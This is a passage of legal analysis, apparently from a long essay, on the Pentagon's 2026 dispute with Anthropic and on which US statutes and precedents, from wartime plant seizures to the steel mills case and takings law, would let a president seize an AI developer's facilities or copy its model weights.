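Besides the contradiction between the two threats of February 24, Lin found the government's later conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of Anthropic. Michael kept negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

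Whether the threats contradicted each other depends on what the danger was. If officials feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its models, the DPA threat makes little sense, because it would have forced a suspected saboteur to supply the military. But if the danger lay in the restrictions, as the D.C. Circuit's reading implies, Claude could be both valuable and risky, and both threats had the same aim. A DPA order would have kept Claude without the contractual restrictions, while exclusion removed Claude along with them.

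This is the best defense of Hegseth's position, but Michael's memorandum does not fit it well. Michael wrote about a "hostile party" and hidden "backdoors", and the Pentagon's lawyers told Lin that they feared "model poisoning". A new contract clause would not fix either problem.

The demand for six more months of service creates a similar tension. Anthropic pointed out in its request for a stay that the Pentagon was telling contractors to stop using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it. A phase-out is reasonable when a buyer depends on a product it has decided to replace, and removing Claude overnight might have done more harm than leaving it in. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon, which skipped advance notice on the ground that it had to act at once, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude during active military operations.

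The demand may not have needed legal force, since Amodei had offered to help with a transition and Anthropic could not switch off the deployed copies. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's changed the terms of the existing contracts, so the Pentagon seems to have planned to use Claude for up to six months under the two restrictions it had just called intolerable.

If Anthropic had withdrawn, the government would have needed a statute to force it to keep supplying Claude. An ordinary priority order under the DPA might have worked, but officials would have had to certify that they needed Claude for national defense while telling a court that Claude endangered national defense.

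### What the threats achieved

The government risks little by threatening to use the DPA, because officials do not have to defend a threat before a judge. If it instead threatens to stop buying from a company, it clearly has the power to do so, and the company has to work out how much business it would lose.

Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract in dispute. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

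Much of that pressure came from Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which government lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. Customers could not know this at the time, and several law firms advised clients to reconsider their ties to the company. The government argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much because its revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had already blocked the measures by then. Without a quick injunction, a company in the same position might have had to give in before any court ruled.

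Neither threat worked on Anthropic, which was still refusing nine months later. Lin wrote that officials had tried to make a public example of the company, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defense contractors. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared the same treatment. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

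Rival developers' agreements give only limited support to the idea that the blacklisting changed their terms. Most of the reported concessions, including xAI's for classified work, came before the February ultimatum, so they could not have been a response to Hegseth's later designation. The developers that made them may have wanted the business, had no objection to the clause, or seen from the January memorandum that the Pentagon would not bargain.

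OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which suggests that OpenAI won some protection. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. The timing shows how quickly a rival could replace Anthropic. It doesn't show that OpenAI accepted terms it would otherwise have refused, because companies rarely negotiate such agreements in a few hours.

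Competition between developers probably did more than fear to get the Pentagon its terms in February. A developer that refuses the terms loses the contract to one that accepts them, even without a government threat. The blacklisting is more likely to affect later negotiations, when a developer that has already signed wants to add a limit or objects to a particular use. Before February, such a company risked only that contract, but now it also has to consider that the Pentagon might order every contractor to remove its model from military work.

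The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens that threat. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition they "manipulate" their products in much the same way as Anthropic. They differ from Anthropic mainly in that the Pentagon has not found their restrictions unreasonable, and it could change its mind. A developer that wants to avoid such a finding has a reason to ask what the Pentagon would object to before deciding what its next model should refuse.

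## Requisition of plants, networks, inventions and model weights

The DPA, as passed in 1950, let the president take property as well as place orders. Title II covered equipment and supplies needed for national defense, and the materials and facilities needed to make or operate them. Before taking anything, the president had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would meet it, and that he had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair terms. The government then had to pay just compensation. The 1950 Act defined "materials" to include technical information and processes, so Title II might have applied to model weights more easily than any law in force today.

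Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. It has not granted an equally general power since. A president who wanted to take an AI company's property would have to rely on narrower laws, most of which Congress wrote for factories, telephone lines or patents.

| Law | When it applies | What the government gets | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
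| Selective Service Act, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A firm refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Possession of the firm's plant, mine or other facility | Fair and just rental |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538 | A firm refuses an order in war or when war is imminent | Possession of a plant that can make arms or necessary supplies | Fair and just rental |
| Communications Act, section 706 (47 U.S.C. 606) | The president proclaims an emergency (radio) or a war or threat of war (wire) | Use, control or closure of stations and facilities | Just compensation for use or control |
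| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | The government uses a patent or copyright without permission | Freedom to go on using it | Whatever the owner wins by suing |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application contains something that could harm national security | The inventor's silence | Compensation for the harm and for any government use |

### Plants that refuse an order

Section 18 is the easier of the two plant-seizure laws to trigger, because it requires neither a war nor an emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president must determine that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. An agency then orders them from a firm that can produce them and tells the firm that the order comes under this law. If the firm refuses, misses the deadline, delivers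 the wrong kind or quality, or will not sell at the agreed price or one determined later, the president may take "immediate possession" of its plant and have an agency operate it. Willful refusal is also a felony with a sentence of up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

Orders above $25 million take longer because the government must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can pass a resolution to block the order. The Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, but the notice and waiting period would probably remain valid. Hegseth gave Amodei three days, whereas a section 18 order as large as Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon agreement would have taken at least two months.

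A January 2021 law moved the parallel power in the military procurement code from section 2538 of title 10 of the U.S. Code to section 4882, effective a year later. Section 4882, *Industrial mobilization*, has no dollar threshold and lets the head of a department decide what price is reasonable. But the power applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent", and Congress has not declared war since 1942. During the Vietnam War, the highest military court interpreted "time of war" to include the undeclared fighting when it calculated a time limit for prosecution, but it required a declaration of war before the military could try a civilian. A company could therefore contest a seizure under section 4882 during a conflict like the one with Iran.

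The 1991 delegation of section 18 covers placing orders but does not seem to include taking possession of a plant, so the president would probably have to make that decision himself.

### The seizures of the Second World War

Section 18 comes from a clause in the 1940 military draft law that allowed seizure only after a firm had refused a government order. In June 1943, after a coal strike, Congress extended the power to plants, mines and facilities where a labor dispute had interrupted war production.

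Most of the wartime experience with seizure comes from labor disputes. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, put the number of seizures in these disputes at more than four dozen, usually at firms that made war materials. Only a tiny share of disputes led to seizure. According to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the War Labor Board handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases between January 1942 and October 1944 and referred 31 of them to the president. The Board could not enforce its own decisions, so seizure was the government's main response when a company or union ignored one.

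Officials usually changed little inside the plants they took over. In one order, President Franklin Roosevelt told the War Department to let the existing managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". Leaving managers in place made sense when they wanted to keep producing and a strike had stopped them, but it was much less useful when the managers themselves refused to cooperate.

Seizing Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer with about 600 stores, proved difficult. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the Board, and some 5,500 employees in Chicago went on strike in April 1944. Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago operations. Avery would not leave his office, so soldiers carried him out. The government held the building, but Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. A Gallup poll found that about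 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The commerce secretary returned the company on May 9, less than two weeks after the soldiers came, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018).

Roosevelt's April order let the commerce secretary exercise "any contractual or other rights of the Company". An official with that power over an AI developer could waive its usage policy without compelling anyone to accept new terms. Section 18, however, provides only for possessing and operating a plant, and does not mention contract rights.

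In December 1944 the government seized Montgomery Ward sites in nine cities after a strike in Detroit. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join the strike. This time the government asked a court to confirm that the seizure was legal.

In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a retailer was a facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of useful goods. Montgomery Ward's own factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold, and the seizure did not include them. Judge Sullivan consulted several dictionaries and found none that defined production to include distribution. He also rejected the government's fallback argument that the president could seize the company without a statute, which the Supreme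 Court took up in the steel mills case seven years later. A divided appeals court reversed Sullivan, holding that production included handling and transporting goods. The war ended before the Supreme Court could settle the question. The government returned the property in October 1945, and the Court vacated the appeals ruling as moot.

The broad reading of "production" is therefore not a binding precedent, though a government lawyer would still cite it. Attorney General Francis Biddle's argument for the first seizure may be more useful to a future government. Montgomery Ward had applied for priority on scarce goods more than 35,000 times, telling officials that it needed them for the war effort. Waxman and Weitzman read Biddle as implying that the company could not call itself essential when that was profitable and deny it when that was inconvenient. An AI developer that has told Washington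 that its models are important to national security could face the same argument.

### Is a data center a plant?

The 1943 power over labor disputes has expired, so the government would have to rely on a developer's refusal of an order. It would also have to show that the developer has a "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of filling that order. A judge would probably readily accept that a data center is a facility, since it is a large building full of industrial equipment and its owners call it one.

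The government would have more trouble showing that a hosted model's answers are "articles or materials", since on an ordinary reading they are neither. In 2015 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent and trade cases, ruled that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. That case concerned a different statute, but it suggests how a court might read a law from 1948. Congress also added services to the DPA's allocation clause but never to section 18. An order under section 18 for access to a model would probably fail before the question of seizure arose.

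A physical product would give the government a better case. In a 2007 patent dispute, the Supreme Court distinguished software in the abstract from a copy on a disk, and accepted that only the copy could be a component of a computer. By similar reasoning, a server with a model installed is an article, and a building where a developer installs models on servers is a facility that produces articles. Although section 4882 refers to "products", which seems to fit software better than "articles", its seizure clause covers only a plant that can "manufacture" arms or necessary supplies, or that the government could readily convert to do so. Few people would describe running a model as manufacturing.

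Congress has provided for seizure more directly in other industries. The U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015) lets the president take over a federally licensed hydroelectric project by written order when he thinks national safety demands it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission order a licensed facility to operate, or enter a plant to recover nuclear material, once Congress has declared a war or national emergency. Operators in both industries accepted this risk when they took a federal license. AI developers need no such license to train or run a model, so the government has no comparable license terms to enforce.

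### Radio stations and wires

Customers reach a hosted model over a network, and the president has separate wartime powers over communications under Section 706 of the Communications Act. After proclaiming any national emergency, the president can let an agency use or control a radio station, but he can do the same with wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. The wire power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner. Congress had given the president power over both wire and radio systems during the First World War, but that authority had lapsed by the time Congress added the present wire power in January 1942, according to a report by the U.S. Congress.

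The president can also close a station and remove its equipment. The text on GovInfo requires compensation for "use or control", so an owner whose station the president only closes may get nothing under this section. An owner who disputes the president's figure receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) emphasizes how much the president can do here without Congress. Some people see the wire power as a "kill switch" for the internet, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*.

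An AI data center only partly fits the phrase "facility or station for wire communication." The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals and sounds by wire or cable, and the facilities and services incidental to it. That describes the building's routers and fiber links, but not the AI chips, which compute the answers that the network transmits. Section 706 also lets the president suspend the communications regulator's rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies.

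The government could therefore make a reasonable case for cutting a developer off from its customers in a war, but a much weaker one for running the developer's model. The U.S. Department of Justice said in an early opinion that a president who can take over a radio station can also stop it from sending particular messages. By the same logic, officials who controlled a data center's network links might block only some of its traffic.

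Another argument, a weak one, relies on the radio clause. The clause mentions devices that emit electromagnetic radiation in a frequency range that includes the speeds at which AI chips run, but the president can close or use such a device only if it is suitable as "a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American transmitters, and servers are not used for navigation. Bullock and colleagues rank the clause among the less promising laws for AI oversight.

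### Inventions, copyrights and foreign property

OpenAI announced its GPT-2 model in 2019 but initially withheld the full version. An online discussion, *Who owns OpenAI's new language model*, soon raised the question of whether copyright would protect the model from government requisition.

Copyright would not stop the government from using a model it already had. Under section 1498 of title 28, the government does not need an emergency to use a patented invention or copyrighted work, and it does not have to ask the owner first. The owner can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same protection covers contractors who act for the government with its authorization.

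Section 1498 is far less useful for obtaining a model, because it does not require anyone to hand over a copy. Developers protect their weights mainly as trade secrets, which the section does not cover. Copyright may not cover weights either, since it protects human authorship and a training program sets their values. The section would be more useful if the government already had the weights and needed a patented technique or copyrighted code to run them.

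The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention from the public. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Outside a war or national emergency, each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks the order risks two years in prison.

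A secrecy order could stop a developer from publishing a training method that it had tried to patent, but it would not give the government a trained model. Developers can largely avoid such orders by not applying for patents. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a more ambitious proposal to classify AI research and regard the Constitution as a significant constraint on such measures.

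The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law in the tariff case, looks stronger at first. Bullock and colleagues place it among the most promising existing laws for AI oversight. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can block or "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He might use it to stop an American developer from serving customers in China.

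IEEPA does not cover an American developer's property if no foreigner has an interest in it. Some large developers have foreign investors, and the government could argue that their shares give them such an interest. An appeals court accepted in 2002 that officials could freeze an American corporation's assets if it held them for the benefit of foreigners, but a minority shareholding in an ordinary company is a much weaker basis for a freeze. A freeze would also not give the government the model. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part.

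### Copying the weights

A developer's model weights are among its most valuable possessions and are easy to take. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, the weights are a single computer file, and access to that file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

The plant-seizure laws are poorly suited to model weights. They require the government to pay rent, which makes sense for a building that the owner cannot use during the seizure and will eventually get back. If the government copies a model's weights, the owner can still use them, and returning the copy means little if the government has made others.

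Courts have faced a similar problem in criminal cases when deciding whether copying a file is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment. In 2001 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that FBI agents had not seized a Russian suspect's data by copying it, because nobody had lost the use of the originals. In 2014 an appeals panel in New York ruled that investigators had seized a man's files by keeping copies for more than two years, because he no longer had exclusive control of the files. The full appeals court later decided that case on other grounds.

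The New York panel's reasoning fits model weights better. Developers spend heavily on security to keep their weights from rivals and foreign governments, and much of the weights' value depends on this secrecy. A forced copy takes part of that value, so it is reasonable to call it a requisition of the weights' use, for which the government should pay.

But none of the laws in the table lets an official simply demand a copy of a file, so calling the copying a requisition does not authorize it. The government might prefer to argue that copying takes nothing, which would make the lack of a requisition statute less important, but it would still need some legal basis for ordering the developer to open its servers. Its most plausible route to the weights under section 18 is to take over a building where the developer keeps them.

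### A refused order under section 18

Suppose a developer sells servers with its model installed, for customers who cannot use the cloud. It owns the workshop where employees load the model and test the servers. It trains new models in its own data center in another state, and serves its other customers from chips it rents from a cloud company.

The Army orders 100 of these servers for $20 million, which is below the threshold for notifying Congress. The order cites section 18 and leaves out the developer's usage policy. The developer refuses to sell without the policy. Section 18 has no exception for a seller's usual terms, although Commerce's rules might supply one if the Army used its normal system for rated orders. Assume a court finds the order valid.

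The president could then have the Army take possession of the workshop. Army officers would control the building, the equipment and any servers in stock. They could also use the copy of the weights stored there, since the workshop can't operate without it. Once they had loaded the model onto the 100 servers, soldiers could use it without agreeing to the usage policy, though its trained refusals would remain.

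The training data center is harder to classify. Section 18 lets the president take "any plant, mine, or other facility" of a firm that refuses, and the wording does not limit this to the site that would have filled the order. But the government must use any facility it seizes to produce articles it requires. It could argue that it needs the data center to train an improved model for the servers. The developer would answer that the Army ordered an existing product, and that research is not production. The developer seems to have the better argument, unless the data center also prepares the models that go into the servers.

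Several things would remain out of reach:

- The rented chips belong to the cloud company, which has not refused anything. The Army would have to place a separate order with that company.
- The employees could quit. Those who stayed would keep the protection of state and federal employment and safety laws.
- The developer's shares, bank accounts and commercial contracts would stay with the developer, because section 18 covers only its facilities.

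Section 18 sets no deadline for returning the workshop. The Army might produce more than the original 100 servers while it held the workshop, because the law lets the government operate a plant to produce whatever articles "may be required". After returning the workshop, the Army could keep the servers it produced there, but it would have a much weaker claim to copy their weights onto thousands of other machines, because section 18 gives it no power to produce anything after it leaves the plant.

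The developer might also have encrypted the weights and stored the key elsewhere, in which case the Army could take over the facility and still be unable to use them. The developer's executives could face prosecution for refusing the order, but section 18 imposes no separate duty to help the officials who take over.

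## Seizure without a statute: the steel mills case

A president who has no suitable statute, or finds the available ones too slow, could claim that the Constitution itself lets him take over an AI company. President Harry Truman made that claim about most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which is still the leading case on the subject.

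### Truman's order

In late 1951 the steel companies and their union could not agree on new contracts. On December 22, days before the old ones expired, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could only recommend a settlement. The union put off its strike while the Board worked. The Board issued its proposals in March. The union accepted them, but the companies did not, and the union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

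Truman signed Executive Order 10340 a few hours before that deadline, directing the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer had the company presidents continue running the mills as operating managers for the government. The order left the companies' existing rights and obligations in place unless Sawyer directed otherwise, and let him set the terms of employment. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. On April 21 he wrote again to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

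Truman could have turned to three statutes:

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let him seize a plant that failed to fill a military order, but the government had not placed any such orders with the mills.
- The DPA still contained its requisition title, which government lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".
- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labor law, let him ask a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. The government argued that the Board had already delayed it for 99.

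Government lawyer Holmes Baldridge told the district court that the seizure relied on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Inherent powers are powers a president claims under the Constitution without needing permission from Congress.

### Why Truman lost

The Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the government did not claim that any act authorized the seizure. In Black's view, Truman had made a policy and ordered officials to carry it out, which is lawmaking, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Black also rejected the argument that Truman could seize the mills as commander in chief. Earlier cases had given commanders broad powers in a theater of war, but Black would not extend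 those powers to labor disputes at home. He also gave no weight to seizures by earlier presidents.

The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted that a president must have specific authority for a seizure. Douglas reasoned that the government must pay for what it takes and that only Congress can provide the money. The remaining four relied more on what Congress had already decided about seizures.

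In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants when a strike endangered the country, but the House rejected the proposal by more than three to one. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, thought this rejection was as clear as a written ban. He also counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits such as a time period or a defined emergency. Those limits would have had little point if Truman could seize the mills without authorization from Congress.

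### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has had the most influence on later courts. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has to rely on his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share the authority. Jackson expected events to matter more here than legal theory.
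3. Congress has expressed or implied its opposition. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson concluded that Congress had opposed the steel seizure, because it had passed laws on when and how the government could take private property and Truman had used none of them. Government lawyers argued that because Truman had lawfully sent troops to Korea, he could seize the steel they needed. Jackson found this argument alarming, since it would let a president expand his power at home by starting a conflict abroad.

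As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California. He now said that seizure was different because the aircraft company had binding defense contracts, the plant contained government property, and its owners had all but consented.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought Truman was carrying out laws Congress had already passed. Congress had voted billions of dollars for weapons and created a program to hold down prices. A shutdown would have stopped weapons production, and the price increase the steel companies wanted would have undermined the program. The defense secretary swore that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military products.

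Vinson also had historical precedent for his view. President Lincoln seized the railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington without a statute, and Congress later confirmed his power to do so. Roosevelt took over several plants before Congress passed the seizure law of 1943. No statute prohibited the steel seizure, and Truman had promised to obey Congress if it objected.

That promise was Vinson's best argument that Truman was not a dictator, but it would be a poor safeguard against other presidents. A law to end a seizure needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a president with the support of just over a third of one house could keep the property.

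### When silence counts as consent

The Supreme Court was more generous to the president in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. To free them, the United States agreed to move American claims against Iran from its own courts to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended those lawsuits. Dames & Moore, which said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant, sued. It lost 8 to 1, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013).

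Justice William Rehnquist found that no statute authorized Reagan to suspend the lawsuits, but he upheld the suspension because he inferred that Congress had consented to it. Presidents had long settled such claims by agreement with foreign governments, at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had set up a commission to distribute the money. Congress had also passed related laws that gave the president wide discretion, and it had not objected to the Iranian deal. Rehnquist treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum between explicit authorization and explicit prohibition, and stressed that his ruling was narrow.

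Morrison (2013) argues in *The Sounds of Silence* that courts should not count congressional inaction for or against a president. The objection also applies to the steel case, because members may reject a proposal for different reasons. When Congress debated a seizure power in 1941, some members opposed it because they thought the president already had it. A White House memorandum from the 1980s, held by the Reagan Library, accepted much of the criticism of treating congressional silence as consent, but strongly objected to using *Dames & Moore* as an example of the problem.

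### A seizure order against an AI developer

Suppose the president orders the commerce secretary to take possession of an AI developer and copy its model weights, citing only his constitutional powers. The government would argue that the order falls in Jackson's zone of twilight because Congress has never voted on seizing AI companies and its 1947 vote was about strikes.

The developer would answer that Jackson looked at what Congress had done about seizing private property in general, not just steel. Congress has kept section 18 but let the DPA's broader requisition power expire. This argument seems strong against taking over the company, which is close to what section 18 regulates. It is weaker against copying the weights, because the Congress of 1948 was not considering anything like them. But even if Congress has been silent about weights, the president would still need some power of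 his own to take them. He could not rely on *Dames & Moore*, because presidents have not made a practice of seizing companies without a statute since 1952.

A developer with Pentagon contracts looks more like North American Aviation than the steel mills did. But Jackson also relied on a 1940 law that allowed the seizure of plants that refused government orders, and on the fact that the owners had all but consented, which a company resisting the Pentagon would be unlikely to do.

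Vinson's reasoning does not fit the seizure of a single AI developer well either. He stressed that nearly all basic steel production would have stopped, and set aside the question of seizing "even a single industrial plant". The commentator jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, accepts that AI labs resemble steel mills in their huge capital costs and importance to other industries, but notes that the lead in AI passes quickly among a few companies. If rivals will sell the military a similar model, the president will find it hard to show that he must seize one particular company's.

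A president would probably look for a statute first, even one that fits badly. In June 2026 commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to order Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented, and Lawfare describes it as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. If a court accepts that the statute applies, the president is acting with Congress's authorization and has a far better chance of winning. The tariff ruling of February 2026 shows that courts will not always accept this.

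### If the DPA has lapsed

If the DPA's main powers lapsed, the president would not gain any power to seize companies, because otherwise he would become stronger whenever Congress took a power away from him.

The lapse might still help the government, because Congress may have missed a deadline while working on an extension, which is much weaker evidence of opposition than the 1947 vote. The president could say that he was only preserving the status quo until Congress acted, as Vinson believed Truman had done. Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property briefly if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it. An order to keep a developer's servers running for the military for two weeks, without copying the weights, would come closest to what he described.

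Past practice weighs against even this limited order. When the Defense Production Act lapsed before the Gulf War, the first President Bush used the military draft law instead of claiming an inherent power.

### War or an attack on the United States

A declaration of war would help the president mainly by bringing other statutes into effect, including one on plants that refuse military orders. If he met their conditions, he would be acting with Congress's authorization. The declaration would not give him a general power to take property. Jackson noted that even in wartime, the Third Amendment allows the military to house soldiers in private homes only as the law prescribes.

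The argument for inherent presidential power is strongest if US territory is attacked. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, expressly left open what a president could do about "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". Justice Tom Clark, also in the majority, thought that where Congress had set no procedure, the president's power depended on how grave the emergency was. Army officers took three river steamers during the Civil War, and the Court later accepted that extreme necessity could justify such a taking if the government proved the emergency and paid the owner.

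If a foreign cyberattack were shutting down power grids and the military needed a developer's servers that night to run its defenses, taking them until the attack ended would resemble taking the steamers. The comparison would fail if the military kept a copy of the model weights for the next year's military planning, because the emergency would have passed and Congress would have had time to act. No court has ruled on either situation.

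The steel case is evidence against the common expectation that judges will defer more to the president during a live conflict. Truman lost even though American casualties in Korea had passed 108,000 and, by Vinson's account, the companies gave no reason to doubt that a shutdown would endanger the country. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance in April 2026 to manage wartime AI procurement supports the expectation, but it is weaker evidence. The president was not claiming a power of his own in that case, because Congress had passed a law that allowed the Pentagon to exclude suppliers.

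Judges usually defer to the president on questions of fact, such as how badly the military needs a model, but they have less reason to defer on whether he has the legal power to take it. The government could cite Rehnquist's view that silence from Congress does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. But Jackson would have given the commander in chief wide latitude only to use force against the outside world, and much less to act against people at home. A war seems more likely to affect whether a judge orders the property returned at once than who finally wins the case.

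### How long a president could hold a company

| Date in 1952 | Event | Days after the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Truman signs the order | 0 |
| April 30 | District judge orders Sawyer to end the seizure; an appeals court suspends that order the same day | 22 |
| May 3 | Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 25 |
| May 12 | Lawyers argue the case | 34 |
| June 2 | Supreme Court rules against Truman | 55 |

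Truman lost in the first court after about three weeks but kept the mills for almost eight weeks. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

An AI developer might get a first ruling sooner than the steel companies did. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. If a higher court then let the government keep a seized developer during the appeal, and the Supreme Court moved as fast as it did in 1952, a reasonable guess is that the government would hold the company for two months. The Court might take longer. President Trump's emergency tariffs stayed in force for about a year before it struck them down.

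The steel companies got working mills back after 55 days. An AI developer that got its offices and data centers back as quickly could still have lost control of its weights, because officials could copy them on the first day. The government argued in 1952 that the owners could seek money later, but the Court answered that the harm to a going business might be impossible to measure. That reasoning would help a developer ask for an immediate ban on copying.

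## What the state would have to pay

Even when a valid statute authorizes the government to take property, it has to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment's takings clause says that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". The U.S. Supreme Court explained the clause's main terms in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). "Property" means the owner's rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing, so it includes a tenant's lease. Whether property has been "taken" depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains, so officials can take a thing by destroying it.

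Many government orders cost a company money without taking anything from it, and for those the government usually owes nothing.

### Taking property or regulating it

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days. It wanted to save equipment and hoped the miners would move to copper mines. Six companies persuaded the Court of Claims that the order was arbitrary and that the government had to pay them. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton stressed that officials had not occupied or used the mines or made the owners sell anything. He treated the owners' losses as a side effect of reasonable wartime regulation.

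An order to stop a large training run would be much like the gold mine order, and the developer would probably get nothing for its idle chips. There is an exception for rules that wipe out all economically beneficial use of a property, but chips that cannot train a model for three months still have plenty of other uses. Otherwise, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*.

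A rated order raises little difficulty, because the government buys the service at the developer's usual price. A set-aside under the DPA is harder to classify, since the reserved chips might sit idle for weeks before an order arrives. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atwater & Co. v. United States* (1927) favors the government here. Officials had pooled coal to speed up shipments, and a coal owner could not recover for the delays or for the fall in prices during them. In 2015, however, the Court made the government pay raisin growers for the share of their crop they had to hand over. A developer that keeps its idle chips seems closer to the coal owner, though its claim would improve if the reservation lasted months.

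In war, the government sometimes owes nothing even for property it destroys. Army engineers blew up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese forces approached, and in 1952 the Supreme Court rejected the owners' claim for compensation. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* quotes the Court as attributing many wartime losses to "the fortunes of war". The same rule might well cover an order to wipe a model from servers that an enemy was about to capture.

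### Customers who lose their supply

In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate from a Pittsburgh mill at well below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned all the plate the mill would make in 1918 and told the mill not to carry out the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

Omnia got no compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Justice George Sutherland accepted that the contract was property, but held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," he wrote. He also considered the total cost, since the government had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, and on Omnia's theory it would have owed money on an "appalling number" of contracts.

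A hospital group that loses its reserved AI capacity to a rated order is in much the same position as Omnia.

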